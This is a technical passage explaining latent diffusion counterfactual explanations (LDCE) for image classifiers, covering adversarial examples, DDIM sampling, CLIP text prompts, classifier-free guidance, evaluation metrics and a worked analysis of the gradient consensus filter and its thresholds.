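# Text prompts as target classes in counterfactual explanations of image classifiers

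## Counterfactual images, diffusion models and text encoders

If an image classifier labels a photograph of a cat "Birman", a counterfactual explanation of that decision is an edited version that the same classifier labels differently, say as "Siamese", after a small change that a person can see and name. Both breeds have blue eyes and dark faces, ears and tails, but a Birman has long fur and white paws. If the edit shortens the fur and leaves the paws alone, this is some evidence that the classifier separates the breeds by fur length. If the edit instead replaces a sofa in the background with a window sill, there is a problem with the classifier or with the method that made the edit.

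*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, by Schrodi, Farid and colleagues, includes an edit from Birman to Siamese for the target classifier OpenCLIP, which names the breed correctly for 90.5% of the pictures in the Oxford Pets collection. "Siamese" is the target class, and the edited picture is the counterfactual image. A text-to-image diffusion model made the edit, guided by the target prompt "a photo of a siamese, a type of pet". Words are a convenient way to name a class because a text-to-image model covers far more of them than any labelled dataset. However, the prompt also brings the diffusion model's representation of a Siamese cat into a picture that is supposed to explain the classifier.

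### Why the pixel gradient yields noise

The usual formal statement of the task is Wachter's objective, after the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who proposed it with two colleagues in 2017. In the notation of Schrodi and colleagues, the counterfactual image is

$$x_{CF} \in \arg\min_{x'} \; \lambda_c\, L(f(x'), y_{CF}) + \lambda_d\, d(x', x_F).$$

Here $x_F$ is the original photograph, $f$ the target classifier and $y_{CF}$ the target class. The loss $L$ is high when $f$ gives "Siamese" a low probability, the distance $d$ grows as $x'$ moves away from the photograph, and the weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_d$ set the relative importance of the two terms. Because a neural network is differentiable, a computer can calculate the direction in which to change all the pixels at once to lower the sum. Gradient descent repeats this step, and it easily changes the label that an ordinary classifier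 assigns.

Optimizing Wachter's objective directly over pixels tends to produce an image that the classifier labels "Siamese" but that still looks like the same Birman to a viewer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the image changes that most increase a network's error and found ones that a viewer can hardly perceive. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different photographs. Researchers call such images adversarial examples.

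*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a well-known explanation of why this happens. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, $w^\top x$, then shifting every value by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. The effect on the score grows with $n$, even though no value changes by more than $\epsilon$. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. If the weights are all about 0.01 in size and $\epsilon$ is 0.007, the score rises by almost 14, whereas shifts with random signs would typically move it by 0.03. In the paper's demonstration on a real network, GoogLeNet, an $\epsilon$ of 0.007 changed the label of a photograph. That is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

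Researchers disagree about whether real networks are linear enough for this argument. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crosses many of the network's linear pieces, more than a line in a random direction does. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a similar vulnerability without treating the network as one linear function. In two-class convolutional networks with random weights, smooth activation functions and a fixed number of layers, a single gradient step flips the label with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs, the length of that step is on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the length of the image vector, where $d$ is the number of input values. For the 256-pixel image, that is about 1/440, times a constant.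 The theorem does not cover OpenCLIP, whose weights are trained, but it suggests that the weakness exists before training.

The noise does have some content. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the perturbations from several networks for one photograph reveals recognisable shapes. For a photograph of a tree frog, the average had the outline of a frog, and subtracting it from the photograph changed DenseNet-121's prediction from "tree frog" (87.5%) to "African chameleon" (81.0%). The method is little help with a single classifier, however, because an average over other networks no longer explains that classifier.

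The same optimisation can therefore produce either an explanation or an adversarial example. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) calls this an apparent paradox, because if the two procedures are formally equivalent, it is unclear why only one of them explains anything. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) gives part of an answer. The classifier has to be wrong about an adversarial example, but it may well be right about a counterfactual. For example, if the edit really has turned the cat into a Siamese, "Siamese" is the correct label.

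Wachter's objective does not favour realistic images unless the distance $d$ does. Image methods therefore also require the result to look like a plausible photograph. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) and *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) both start from the failure of pixel optimisation to produce such images, and use a diffusion model to impose this requirement.

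### How a diffusion model builds an image

A diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this could produce high-quality images. Training takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\, \epsilon.$$

The step number $t$ runs from 1 to 1,000 in their experiments. As $t$ increases, $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so $x_1$ is almost the photograph and $x_{1000}$ is almost pure noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ is trained to predict the noise from $x_t$ and $t$. Its loss is the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$, averaged over images, noise samples and steps.

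A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the image. Solving the mixing equation for $x_0$ gives the clean estimate

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\,x_t \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{\alpha_t}-1}\;\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

Suppose one pixel has the value 0.8, $\alpha_t$ is 0.25 and the noise at that pixel is −0.4. The noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866 × 0.4, or 0.054. If the network predicts noise of −0.3 instead of −0.4, the clean estimate is 0.63 instead of 0.8. An error of 0.1 in the noise becomes an error of 0.17 in the clean estimate, and the multiplier rises as $\alpha_t$ shrinks. Clean estimates are therefore rough at high noise levels, which is a problem for any method that applies a classifier to the image before it is finished.

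The next move is to take a step towards that estimate. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, put the estimate back into the mixing equation at a slightly lower noise level and reuse the predicted noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

With $\alpha_{t-1}$ at 0.36, the DDIM step moves the pixel in the example from 0.054 to about 0.14. Unlike the sampler of Ho and colleagues, DDIM adds no fresh random noise at each step, so the starting noise determines the final image. The same trained network works with both samplers because the training loss depends only on how each noisy image relates to the clean one, not on the path between noise levels. DDIM can also skip most of the steps, and Song and colleagues report that it produces samples 10 to 50 times faster than the earlier sampler.

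Determinism also helps with editing. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) explains that the DDIM process can run backwards, from a photograph to the noise that reproduces it very accurately. An editing method can then denoise that noise under a new instruction. It can instead add random noise to the photograph, but then each random seed leads to a somewhat different counterfactual image. Stopping partway to full noise preserves the cat's pose and the room around it, while letting finer details change.

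Stable Diffusion, the text-to-image model that all three of these editing methods use, denoises a compressed version of the image. An encoder turns the photograph $x$ into a latent $z$, the diffusion steps run on $z$, and a decoder $D$ turns the result back into pixels. For a 256-pixel image, the latent has 4,096 numbers instead of 196,608. Compression discards more fine pixel detail than content, which is partly why Schrodi and colleagues work in latent space. Working there lowers the risk of adversarial noise but doesn't remove it. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a classifier's output can also vary erratically among realistic images, so an edit may stay realistic throughout and still exploit a quirk of the classifier.

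### A label from a list or a phrase

Without further input, a diffusion model generates an arbitrary image that resembles its training data. Generating an image of a Siamese cat requires giving the noise predictor a condition $c$, so that it computes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$.

A class-conditional model takes $c$ from a fixed list of numbered classes and learns a vector for each one during training. The class-conditional model that Schrodi and colleagues use was trained on ImageNet, whose thousand classes include the Siamese cat but not the Birman. It could therefore help edit a Birman into a Siamese, but not the reverse.

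A text-conditional model takes a phrase. In Stable Diffusion the phrase first passes through a text encoder, the language half of a system called CLIP. The encoder splits the phrase into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a vector for each. These vectors are the text embedding, and they reach the denoising network through its cross-attention layers. At such a layer, each position in the latent produces a query vector $q$, and each token $j$ produces a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The position then receives

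$$\sum_j \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) v_j,$$

a weighted average of the token values, with $d_k$ the length of a key. A position on the cat's flank can put most of its weight on "siamese" and a position on the carpet hardly any. The weights thus form a rough map of where in the picture a word takes effect, and Augustin and colleagues use that map to locate the object they want to change.

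What the vector for "siamese" contains depends on how CLIP learned it. OpenAI, which released CLIP in 2021, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on pictures from the web and the text that came with them. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the procedure computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$. The loss for image $i$ is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},$$

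where the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the softmax separates the captions, and a matching term runs from captions to images. Lowering the loss draws each picture towards its own caption and away from the other $N-1$. No list of classes appears anywhere in this. "Siamese" comes to stand for whatever separates pictures with that word in the caption from pictures without it, and that may include a good deal besides the cat.

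The same comparison turns CLIP into a classifier. A user writes one caption per class, encodes them all, and picks the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity to the image. This is called zero-shot classification, and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, uses it to distinguish a Birman from a Siamese. In the opening example, the word "siamese" therefore defines the classifier's target class and also steers the diffusion model through a separate text encoder. With a classifier such as ResNet-50, which learned a thousand numbered outputs from labelled photographs, only the diffusion model uses the word, so there is no guarantee that the word and the numbered output refer to the same things.

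### Guidance and the implicit classifier

Supplying the prompt makes Siamese cats more likely, though often not likely enough, and the target classifier has no influence on the result at all. Guidance strengthens the pull of a condition, and it can also let a classifier take part. It follows from Bayes' rule, which for a noisy image $x_t$ and a condition $c$ reads $p(x_t|c) = p(c|x_t)\,p(x_t)/p(c)$. Take logarithms and differentiate with respect to the image. The term $p(c)$ does not depend on the image and drops out:

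$$\nabla \log p(x_t|c) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(c|x_t).$$

On the right, $\nabla \log p(x_t)$ points towards more plausible images, and $\nabla \log p(c|x_t)$ towards images that a classifier would label $c$. The noise predictor already supplies the plausibility part. Removing noise makes an image more plausible, and for Gaussian noise the exact relation is $\nabla \log p(x_t) \approx -\epsilon_\theta(x_t)/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. Substituting this, and multiplying the classifier's share by a guidance scale $\eta$, gives classifier guidance:

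$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) - \eta\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla \log p_\phi(c|x_t).$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and a larger value exaggerates the class.

Any differentiable classifier can replace $p_\phi$, including the one under study. But an ordinary classifier has learned from clean photographs, and partly noised images are unlike its training data. One could train a noise-tolerant classifier, but it would not be the one that needs explaining. An easier way is to compute the clean estimate, decode it to pixels, feed the result to the target classifier and backpropagate the gradient to the noisy latent, although early estimates are rough.

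Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced, does without a separate classifier. They blank out the condition for a random share of the training examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with the condition, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)$, and without it, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)$. Rearranging Bayes' rule then yields

$$\nabla \log p(c|x_t) = \nabla \log p(x_t|c) - \nabla \log p(x_t) \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}.$$

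The difference between two noise predictions behaves like the gradient of a classifier, although nobody trained one. This difference is the implicit classifier. Putting it into the guidance formula gives

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + \eta\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\bigr).$$

Jeanneret and colleagues write the same rule with $\eta = 1 + w$ and interpret the difference as a gradient towards images that fit the prompt.

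The target classifier and the implicit classifier both nominally estimate the gradient of $\log p(c|x)$, but $p$ comes from a different model in each case. If the target classifier recognises Siamese cats partly by the velvet cushions on which breeders photograph them, its gradient will add a cushion to the picture. The implicit classifier's gradient reflects what Stable Diffusion learned from captioned images, so it may add no cushion, or a different prop.

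### Scoring a counterfactual image

The first measure to check is the flip rate, the share of counterfactual images that the target classifier assigns to the target class. Adversarial noise can produce a flip rate of 100%. To measure how much this matters, Bender and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the classifier from a different random start. A flip that depends on some accident of the original's weights should not carry over to the copy. One test used face photographs in which a copyright tag was correlated with smiling. The tag is a spurious feature, meaning that the classifier can use it although it is no part of what "smiling" means. DiME, an earlier diffusion-based method, flipped 88.5% of the images, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over to the copy. An imperfect copy could account for some of the loss, but the method of Bender and colleagues flipped 94% of the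 images in the same test, and all of those flips carried over.

Two scores, FID and sFID, measure realism, and lower is better for both. FID compares the statistics of real and counterfactual images, using the mean and covariance of features from a standard network, Inception-v3. It favours methods that barely change the input, since returning every photograph unchanged would give a perfect score of zero. sFID removes this advantage by splitting the photographs into two halves, comparing the counterfactual images from one half with the originals of the other, and averaging over both directions. The correction can be large. In Schrodi and colleagues' comparison on smiles in celebrity portraits, a version of the method ACE that pastes original pixels back into the result had an FID of 3.21, against 18.1 for DiME. Their sFIDs were closer, at 20.2 for ACE and 27.7 for DiME.

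Neither score involves the target classifier, so a flawless picture of a Siamese cat scores well even if none of the changes affect the classifier's output. Bender and colleagues argue that an unattractive counterfactual that exposes the right feature is worth more than an attractive one that doesn't.

SimSiam similarity, or S3, is the cosine similarity between the original and the counterfactual image in the features of SimSiam, a network trained without labels. Researchers disagree on whether higher or lower values are better. The ACE paper introduced S3 as a measure of closeness, so higher was better. Schrodi and colleagues found a strong negative correlation with the flip rate (rank correlation −0.83), interpreted low values as a sign of real semantic change, and treated lower as better. Under either interpretation, S3 measures how much the content changed but not whether the change was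 relevant to the decision, so changing an animal's fur and changing a sofa both lower it.

COUT copies pixels from the counterfactual image into the original in batches, the most heavily changed first, and records the classifier's scores for the old class and the target class after each batch. The result is the area under the target-class curve minus the area under the old-class curve. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a high value means that a few changed pixels account for most of the shift from the old class to the target class. Because the scores come from the classifier under study, COUT does not measure whether those pixels form a feature that a person would recognise, and a compact adversarial patch could score very well.

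### Where the words enter

A target prompt can enter the process at different points, and its position affects what the finished picture can reveal about the classifier.

The text embedding alone can determine the edit. The denoiser is conditioned on the target class's embedding and uses no gradient from the target classifier, so the image shows whatever that embedding represents. With an ordinary prompt, this would be a Siamese cat as Stable Diffusion represents it, not as the classifier does. Jeanneret and colleagues use this approach in their method TIME, and therefore learn the embeddings from images grouped by the classifier's predictions.

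Text can also act as a filter. LDCE, by Schrodi and colleagues, changes the image using the target classifier's gradient and keeps only the parts of that gradient selected by the implicit classifier, conditioned on the prompt. The prompt adds no features of its own, but it can filter out one that the classifier uses, such as the velvet cushion, if the text model does not associate cushions with the breed.

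A third use is to initialise an optimisation. DiG-IN, from Augustin and colleagues, swaps the class name in a caption of the photograph, generates a first version from the new caption, and then adjusts it to raise the target classifier's confidence in the new class while staying close to the original. Augustin and colleagues found that the classifier often has low confidence in the new class for the text-only version, which also changes more of the picture than necessary. The optimisation is meant to correct both faults, but because it starts from the text-only version, details from that version can remain in the final image even if they weren't needed to change the classifier's prediction.

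## LDCE: a text prompt that filters the classifier's gradient

Schrodi and colleagues at the University of Freiburg posted a preprint on Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations (LDCE) in October 2023 and published a revised paper at the German Conference on Pattern Recognition in September 2024. LDCE has a class-conditional version, LDCE-cls, and a text version, LDCE-txt, which uses Stable Diffusion and a target prompt. No part of LDCE-txt needs training on the kind of images the target classifier was built for, so the same diffusion model works for pets, flowers, faces and the thousand classes of ImageNet.

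Schrodi and colleagues developed the consensus filter after trying simpler methods. They report in the preprint that gradient descent on Wachter's objective in the autoencoder's latent space produced only imperceptible, adversarial changes. Running a diffusion model on the latents, guided by the target classifier's gradient, produced visible changes, but the pictures were blurry and unrealistic. The filter compares the target classifier's gradient with the implicit classifier's at each place in the picture and sets the target classifier's gradient to zero where the two differ too much. On ImageNet, this lowered the FID of LDCE-txt from 38.0 to 21.0, but it also lowered the flip rate from 98.5% to 84.4%.

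The implicit classifier is a sensible reference because deriving it doesn't involve attacking a network. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) point out that following an image classifier's gradient can amount to an adversarial attack on that classifier, whereas the difference between two noise predictions contains no such gradient. If a direction only exploits a quirk of ResNet-50, there is no particular reason for Stable Diffusion's noise predictions to agree with it.

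This reference is imperfect, however. A neural network's noise predictions need not be the gradient of any function, so Ho and Salimans warn that the learned difference is in general not the gradient of any classifier. They also cite evidence that classifiers derived from generative models tend to perform worse than classifiers trained directly for the task.

### The target prompts

LDCE-txt makes a target prompt by putting the name of the target class into a template. Schrodi and colleagues use one template per dataset, in the style of CLIP's prompts:

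| Dataset | Target classifier | Template |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | a photo of a {category name}. |
| Oxford Pets | OpenCLIP | a photo of a {category name}, a type of pet. |
| Oxford Flowers 102 | DINO with a linear classifier | a photo of a {category name}, a type of flower. |
| CelebA HQ (celebrity portraits) | DenseNet-121 | a photo of a {attribute name} person. |

For the portraits, the attribute is "smiling", "non-smiling", "old" or "young", so the template can produce the ungrammatical "a photo of a old person". The ending "a type of pet" helps with breed names such as "boxer", which can also mean an athlete. ImageNet prompts have no such ending, even for ambiguous names such as "kite", which is a bird of prey in ImageNet. Schrodi and colleagues did not tune the wording and expect that better prompts could improve the results.

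The prompt never names the original class. To turn an image of either a Birman or a sphynx into one of a Siamese cat, LDCE uses "a photo of a siamese, a type of pet" and compares it with an empty prompt rather than with "a photo of a birman". The resulting direction therefore leads from pictures in general towards pictures of Siamese cats. It can include blue eyes, which a Birman already has, as well as the short fur that distinguishes a Siamese from a Birman.

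Schrodi and colleagues mostly chose target classes close to the original. For ImageNet, they drew one of the four nearest classes in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. For pets and flowers, they used SimSiam to find the five most similar images from other classes and took the class of one of them at random. For portraits, they used the opposite attribute as the target.

All four templates use the diffusion model miniSD, a variant of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for images of 256 by 256 pixels. According to Lambda Labs' *miniSD diffusers*, the attention layers of the denoising network were trained for 22,000 steps, and then the whole network for 66,000. The text encoder was not trained, so the word "siamese" has the same text embedding as in the original model. The training images came from a subset of the LAION web collection selected for predicted visual appeal, and they may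 well look better on average than the photographs in ImageNet.

### From photograph to counterfactual image

The algorithm in the preprint first encodes the photograph $x_F$ as a latent, then mixes in random noise up to a starting step $T$, which is 191 for ImageNet and Oxford Pets. LDCE uses every second one of the model's 1,000 noise levels, so this is step 191 of 500, or 38% of the way to pure noise. On Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, $\alpha_T$ is about 0.45 at that point, so the photograph and the noise have almost equal weight. Because the result depends on the random seed, Schrodi and colleagues recommend making several counterfactual images of each photograph.

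The rest of the algorithm is a loop from step $T$ down to 0. At each step, the denoising network predicts the noise in the current latent twice, once with an empty prompt and once with the target prompt $c$:

$$\epsilon_\varnothing = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing), \qquad \epsilon_c = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c).$$

To produce the target classifier's input, LDCE computes the clean estimate from $\epsilon_\varnothing$ and decodes it to a picture $\hat{x}_0$. This estimate uses the empty prompt, so the target prompt has not already pushed the picture towards the target class at this step. LDCE also saves time by estimating the clean image in a single jump. DiME, the earlier method, ran the entire remaining denoising process at every step, so its running time grows with the square of the number of steps. LDCE-txt took 156 seconds to make four counterfactual images on one RTX 3090 graphics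 card.

From the clean estimate, LDCE calculates two gradients with respect to the noisy latent:

$$g = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{z_t} L(f(\hat{x}_0), y_{CF}), \qquad h = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{z_t}\, d(\hat{x}_0, x_F).$$

The classifier gradient $g$ describes how changes to the latent affect the loss for the target class. The distance gradient $h$ describes how they affect the distance from the photograph. Schrodi and colleagues measure this distance as the sum of absolute pixel differences because it favours a few changes over many slight ones. Computing either gradient requires backpropagation through the decoder and the denoising network, and computing $g$ also requires backpropagation through the target classifier.

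The preprint gives $g$ a plus sign, as above, while the published paper writes $-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\nabla_{z_t} L$. The plus is consistent with Wachter's objective, in which $L$ is a loss that the edit should lower. With the common choice $L = -\log p(y_{CF}|x)$, the gradient of $L$ is $-\nabla \log p$. Classifier guidance subtracts $\nabla \log p$ from the predicted noise, which is the same as adding $\nabla L$. The implicit classifier's gradient is likewise the difference $\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing$ with a minus sign and a scaling factor. So $g$ and $\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing$ both point away from the target class, and the sampler moves the latent towards the class by removing them along with the noise. The minus sign in the published paper would be right if $L$ stood for the log-probability of the target class. The formulas below treat $L$ as a loss and keep the plus.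 Changing the sign of only one of the two vectors would turn an angle of 30 degrees into one of 150, and the filter would keep the places where the classifier and the prompt disagree most.

The comparison takes place separately in each patch $i$ of the latent. Writing $p = \epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing$ for the prompt direction, the angle $\varphi_i$ in a patch satisfies

$$\cos\varphi_i = \frac{g_i \cdot p_i}{\|g_i\|\,\|p_i\|}.$$

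The filter then applies a threshold $\gamma$:

$$\tilde{g}_i = \begin{cases} g_i & \text{if } \varphi_i \le \gamma,\\ 0 & \text{if } \varphi_i > \gamma. \end{cases}$$

Schrodi and colleagues chose the smallest possible patch, a single position in the latent with all its channels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) lists latents of 32 by 32 positions with four channels for its text-to-image model, and Stable Diffusion has the same layout at this image size. LDCE-txt therefore compares 1,024 pairs of four-number vectors at each step, and each pair corresponds to a square of 8 by 8 pixels. For the class-conditional ImageNet model, the kind that LDCE-cls uses, the paper lists 64 by 64 positions with three channels, so LDCE-cls compares 4,096 pairs of three-number vectors.

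The distance gradient does not go through the filter. LDCE scales the filtered classifier gradient and the distance gradient to length one, weights them, and adds them to the noise prediction for the empty prompt:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + \eta\left(\lambda_c \frac{\tilde{g}}{\|\tilde{g}\|} + \lambda_d \frac{h}{\|h\|}\right)\|\epsilon_c\|.$$

A DDIM step with $\hat{\epsilon}$ in place of the predicted noise gives the next, slightly cleaner latent. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into the counterfactual image. Schrodi and colleagues found from the intermediate images that early steps change blobs and outlines, while later steps change textures.

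### A worked example with two patches

Suppose a photograph shows a soccer ball on grass, ResNet-50 is the target classifier, and the target prompt is "a photo of a golf ball". The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real run. Imagine that the latent has only two patches, one on the ball and one on the grass, and that the prompt direction is the same in both:

$$p = (0.5,\; 0.4,\; 0.1,\; 0.1).$$

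On the ball, the classifier gradient is $(0.6, 0.2, -0.1, 0.3)$. Its dot product with the prompt direction is

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2 - 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.40.$$

The prompt direction has length 0.656 and the gradient 0.707, so the cosine is 0.40 / (0.656 × 0.707), or 0.863. The angle is about 30 degrees, below the 50-degree threshold that LDCE-txt uses for ImageNet, so the patch passes.

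On the grass, the classifier gradient is $(0.3, -0.5, 0.2, 0.4)$. It is slightly longer, at 0.735, but the positive and negative products nearly cancel:

$$0.5 \times 0.3 - 0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.01.$$

The cosine is 0.02, an angle of about 89 degrees, so the filter replaces all four numbers with zeros. If ResNet-50's gradient would have changed the grass to make "golf ball" more likely, this step omits that change.

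The filter lets the gradient on the ball through unchanged, so its third number is still −0.1, although the prompt direction has +0.1 there. The gradient has a length of 0.707, with a component of 0.61 along the prompt direction and one of 0.36 perpendicular to it. For a patch exactly at the 50-degree threshold, the perpendicular component is the larger one, at 77% of the gradient's length against 64% for the component along the prompt direction. The filter can therefore let through a large component that the prompt does not support.

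This is the main difference from ordinary text-guided generation, where the sampler adds a multiple of $p$ itself. LDCE uses $p$ only to compute the angle that decides which parts of the classifier's gradient to keep. If that gradient is zero in a patch, the prompt can't add anything there. The paper's formula allows other values in place of the zeros, and using $p$ would let the prompt draw parts of the target class on its own. Schrodi and colleagues chose zeros so that only the target classifier and the diffusion model's prediction for the empty prompt shape the image.

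The length of the prompt direction makes no difference, so with $p = (0.005, 0.004, 0.001, 0.001)$ both angles would be the same as before. In background regions where the target prompt hardly affects the predicted noise, the small remaining difference may have an almost arbitrary direction, yet the filter uses it in the same way as a large difference on the ball.

### The effect of normalising after the filter

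Before the filter, the gradient over both patches has length $\sqrt{0.50 + 0.54} = 1.02$. If LDCE normalised this unfiltered gradient, the part on the ball would have length 0.707 / 1.02, or 0.69. Because the filter sets the grass patch's gradient to zero, only the ball's gradient remains, and normalising brings it to length 1. Its numbers become $(0.85, 0.28, -0.14, 0.42)$ instead of $(0.59, 0.20, -0.10, 0.29)$, which makes the ball's gradient about 44% stronger than it would be without the filter.

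The filter therefore keeps the classifier's overall influence the same but concentrates it in fewer patches. This effect can be much larger in a real latent. If 12% of the patches survive and all gradients have similar lengths, each surviving gradient becomes $1/\sqrt{0.12}$, or about 2.9, times as strong.

Normalising also cancels the factor $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ in $g$ and $h$, which multiplies every number in the gradient equally and so doesn't affect the angles either. It also keeps the classifier's push from fading as the edit succeeds. A classifier that already gives "golf ball" a probability of 99.9% usually has a very small loss gradient, but LDCE scales that gradient back up to full length. LDCE rescales the pull towards the original photograph in the same way, so the ratio of $\lambda_c$ to $\lambda_d$, which is 3.3 to 1 for ImageNet, fixes the balance between the two at every step.

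The prompt also affects the edit through the last factor in the update, $\|\epsilon_c\|$. In the preprint's algorithm, this factor is the size of the prompted noise prediction, and it scales the classifier and distance terms. It is one number for the whole latent, so it can change the guidance's length but not its direction. It probably varies little from prompt to prompt, because the network learned to predict noise with a variance of one in each of 4,096 numbers, and such noise has a length of about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$.

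Taken literally, the formula makes the guidance very strong. With $\eta = 2$ and the ImageNet weight $\lambda_c = 3.95$, the classifier term is 7.9 times as long as the prompted noise prediction. Each DDIM step applies only a small fraction of this to the latent, because neighbouring noise levels differ little, but there are 191 steps. The published paper omits the algorithm listing and describes only adding the filtered gradient to the prediction for the empty prompt, so anyone reimplementing LDCE from that paper alone would have to work out the scaling again.

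### How much a random gradient would pass

Whether a threshold of 50 degrees is lenient or strict depends on the baseline. A useful one is a classifier gradient that is unrelated to the target class and points in a random direction in each patch.

With four channels, the possible directions form the surface of a sphere in four-dimensional space. Those at an angle $\varphi$ from the prompt direction form an ordinary sphere of radius $\sin\varphi$, whose area is $4\pi\sin^2\varphi$. The probability of an angle is therefore proportional to $\sin^2\varphi$, and the share of random gradients within the threshold is

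$$\frac{\int_0^\gamma \sin^2\varphi\, d\varphi}{\int_0^\pi \sin^2\varphi\, d\varphi} = \frac{\gamma - \sin\gamma\cos\gamma}{\pi},$$

with $\gamma$ in radians. Fifty degrees is 0.873 radians, which gives (0.873 − 0.766 × 0.643)/π, or 12%. About 124 of the 1,024 patches would pass at each step by luck alone.

With three channels, the directions at angle $\varphi$ form a circle of circumference $2\pi\sin\varphi$, so the probability is proportional to $\sin\varphi$. The share is $(1-\cos\gamma)/2$. The table uses the appropriate formula for each setting that Schrodi and colleagues list.

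| Version and dataset | Threshold $\gamma$ | Random gradients that pass | Starting step $T$ | $\lambda_c$ | $\lambda_d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDCE-txt, ImageNet | 50° | 12% | 191 | 3.95 | 1.2 |
| LDCE-txt, Oxford Pets | 45° | 9% | 191 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| LDCE-txt, Oxford Flowers | 45° | 9% | 250 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| LDCE-txt, CelebA HQ, preprint | 55° | 16% | 200 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| LDCE-txt, CelebA HQ, published paper | 90° | 50% | 160 | 3.95 | 3.5 |
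| LDCE-cls, ImageNet | 45° | 15% | 191 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

On ImageNet, LDCE-txt has the wider angle but lets through fewer random gradients than LDCE-cls, because a random direction is less likely to fall within a given angle of another when there are more channels. LDCE-txt would need a threshold of about 54 degrees to let through as many.

Patch size has an even larger effect. In LDCE-txt, a patch of two by two positions has 16 numbers, and only about 0.3% of random gradients would come within 50 degrees of the prompt direction. If LDCE compared all 4,096 numbers of the latent at once, nearly all random gradients would be within three degrees of perpendicular to the prompt direction. These thresholds are therefore hard to interpret without the patch size. Schrodi and colleagues set them by hand after trying the method on 10 to 20 examples.

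The threshold for faces changed the most between the two versions of the paper, from 55 degrees in the preprint to 90 degrees in the published version. At 90 degrees, the filter removes a patch only if its dot product with the prompt direction is negative, so the grass patch in the example above, at 89 degrees, would pass. The commands on Schrodi and colleagues' code page still use 55 degrees and the preprint's weights for CelebA HQ, so a user who runs them gets a much stricter filter than the published paper describes.

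Real gradients are unlikely to be uniformly random, because they pass backwards through the decoder and the denoising network, which probably favour some combinations of channels over others. The chance rates are still a useful baseline for a measured pass rate. If about 12% of patches passed on ImageNet, the classifier and prompt would agree no more often than by chance. Neither version of the paper reports how many patches pass.

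The patches that pass by luck do not cancel out, either. Those within 50 degrees of the prompt direction all lean towards it, and for random gradients the average cosine among them is

$$\frac{\int_0^\gamma \cos\varphi\,\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi}{\int_0^\gamma \sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi} = \frac{2\sin^3\gamma}{3\,(\gamma - \sin\gamma\cos\gamma)} \approx 0.79.$$

If the classifier's gradient were pure noise, it would average to zero over all patches before the filter, but after the filter it would pull consistently towards the prompt's version of a golf ball. Normalising would then scale that pull up to full strength.

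## Class label or text prompt: the two versions of LDCE compared

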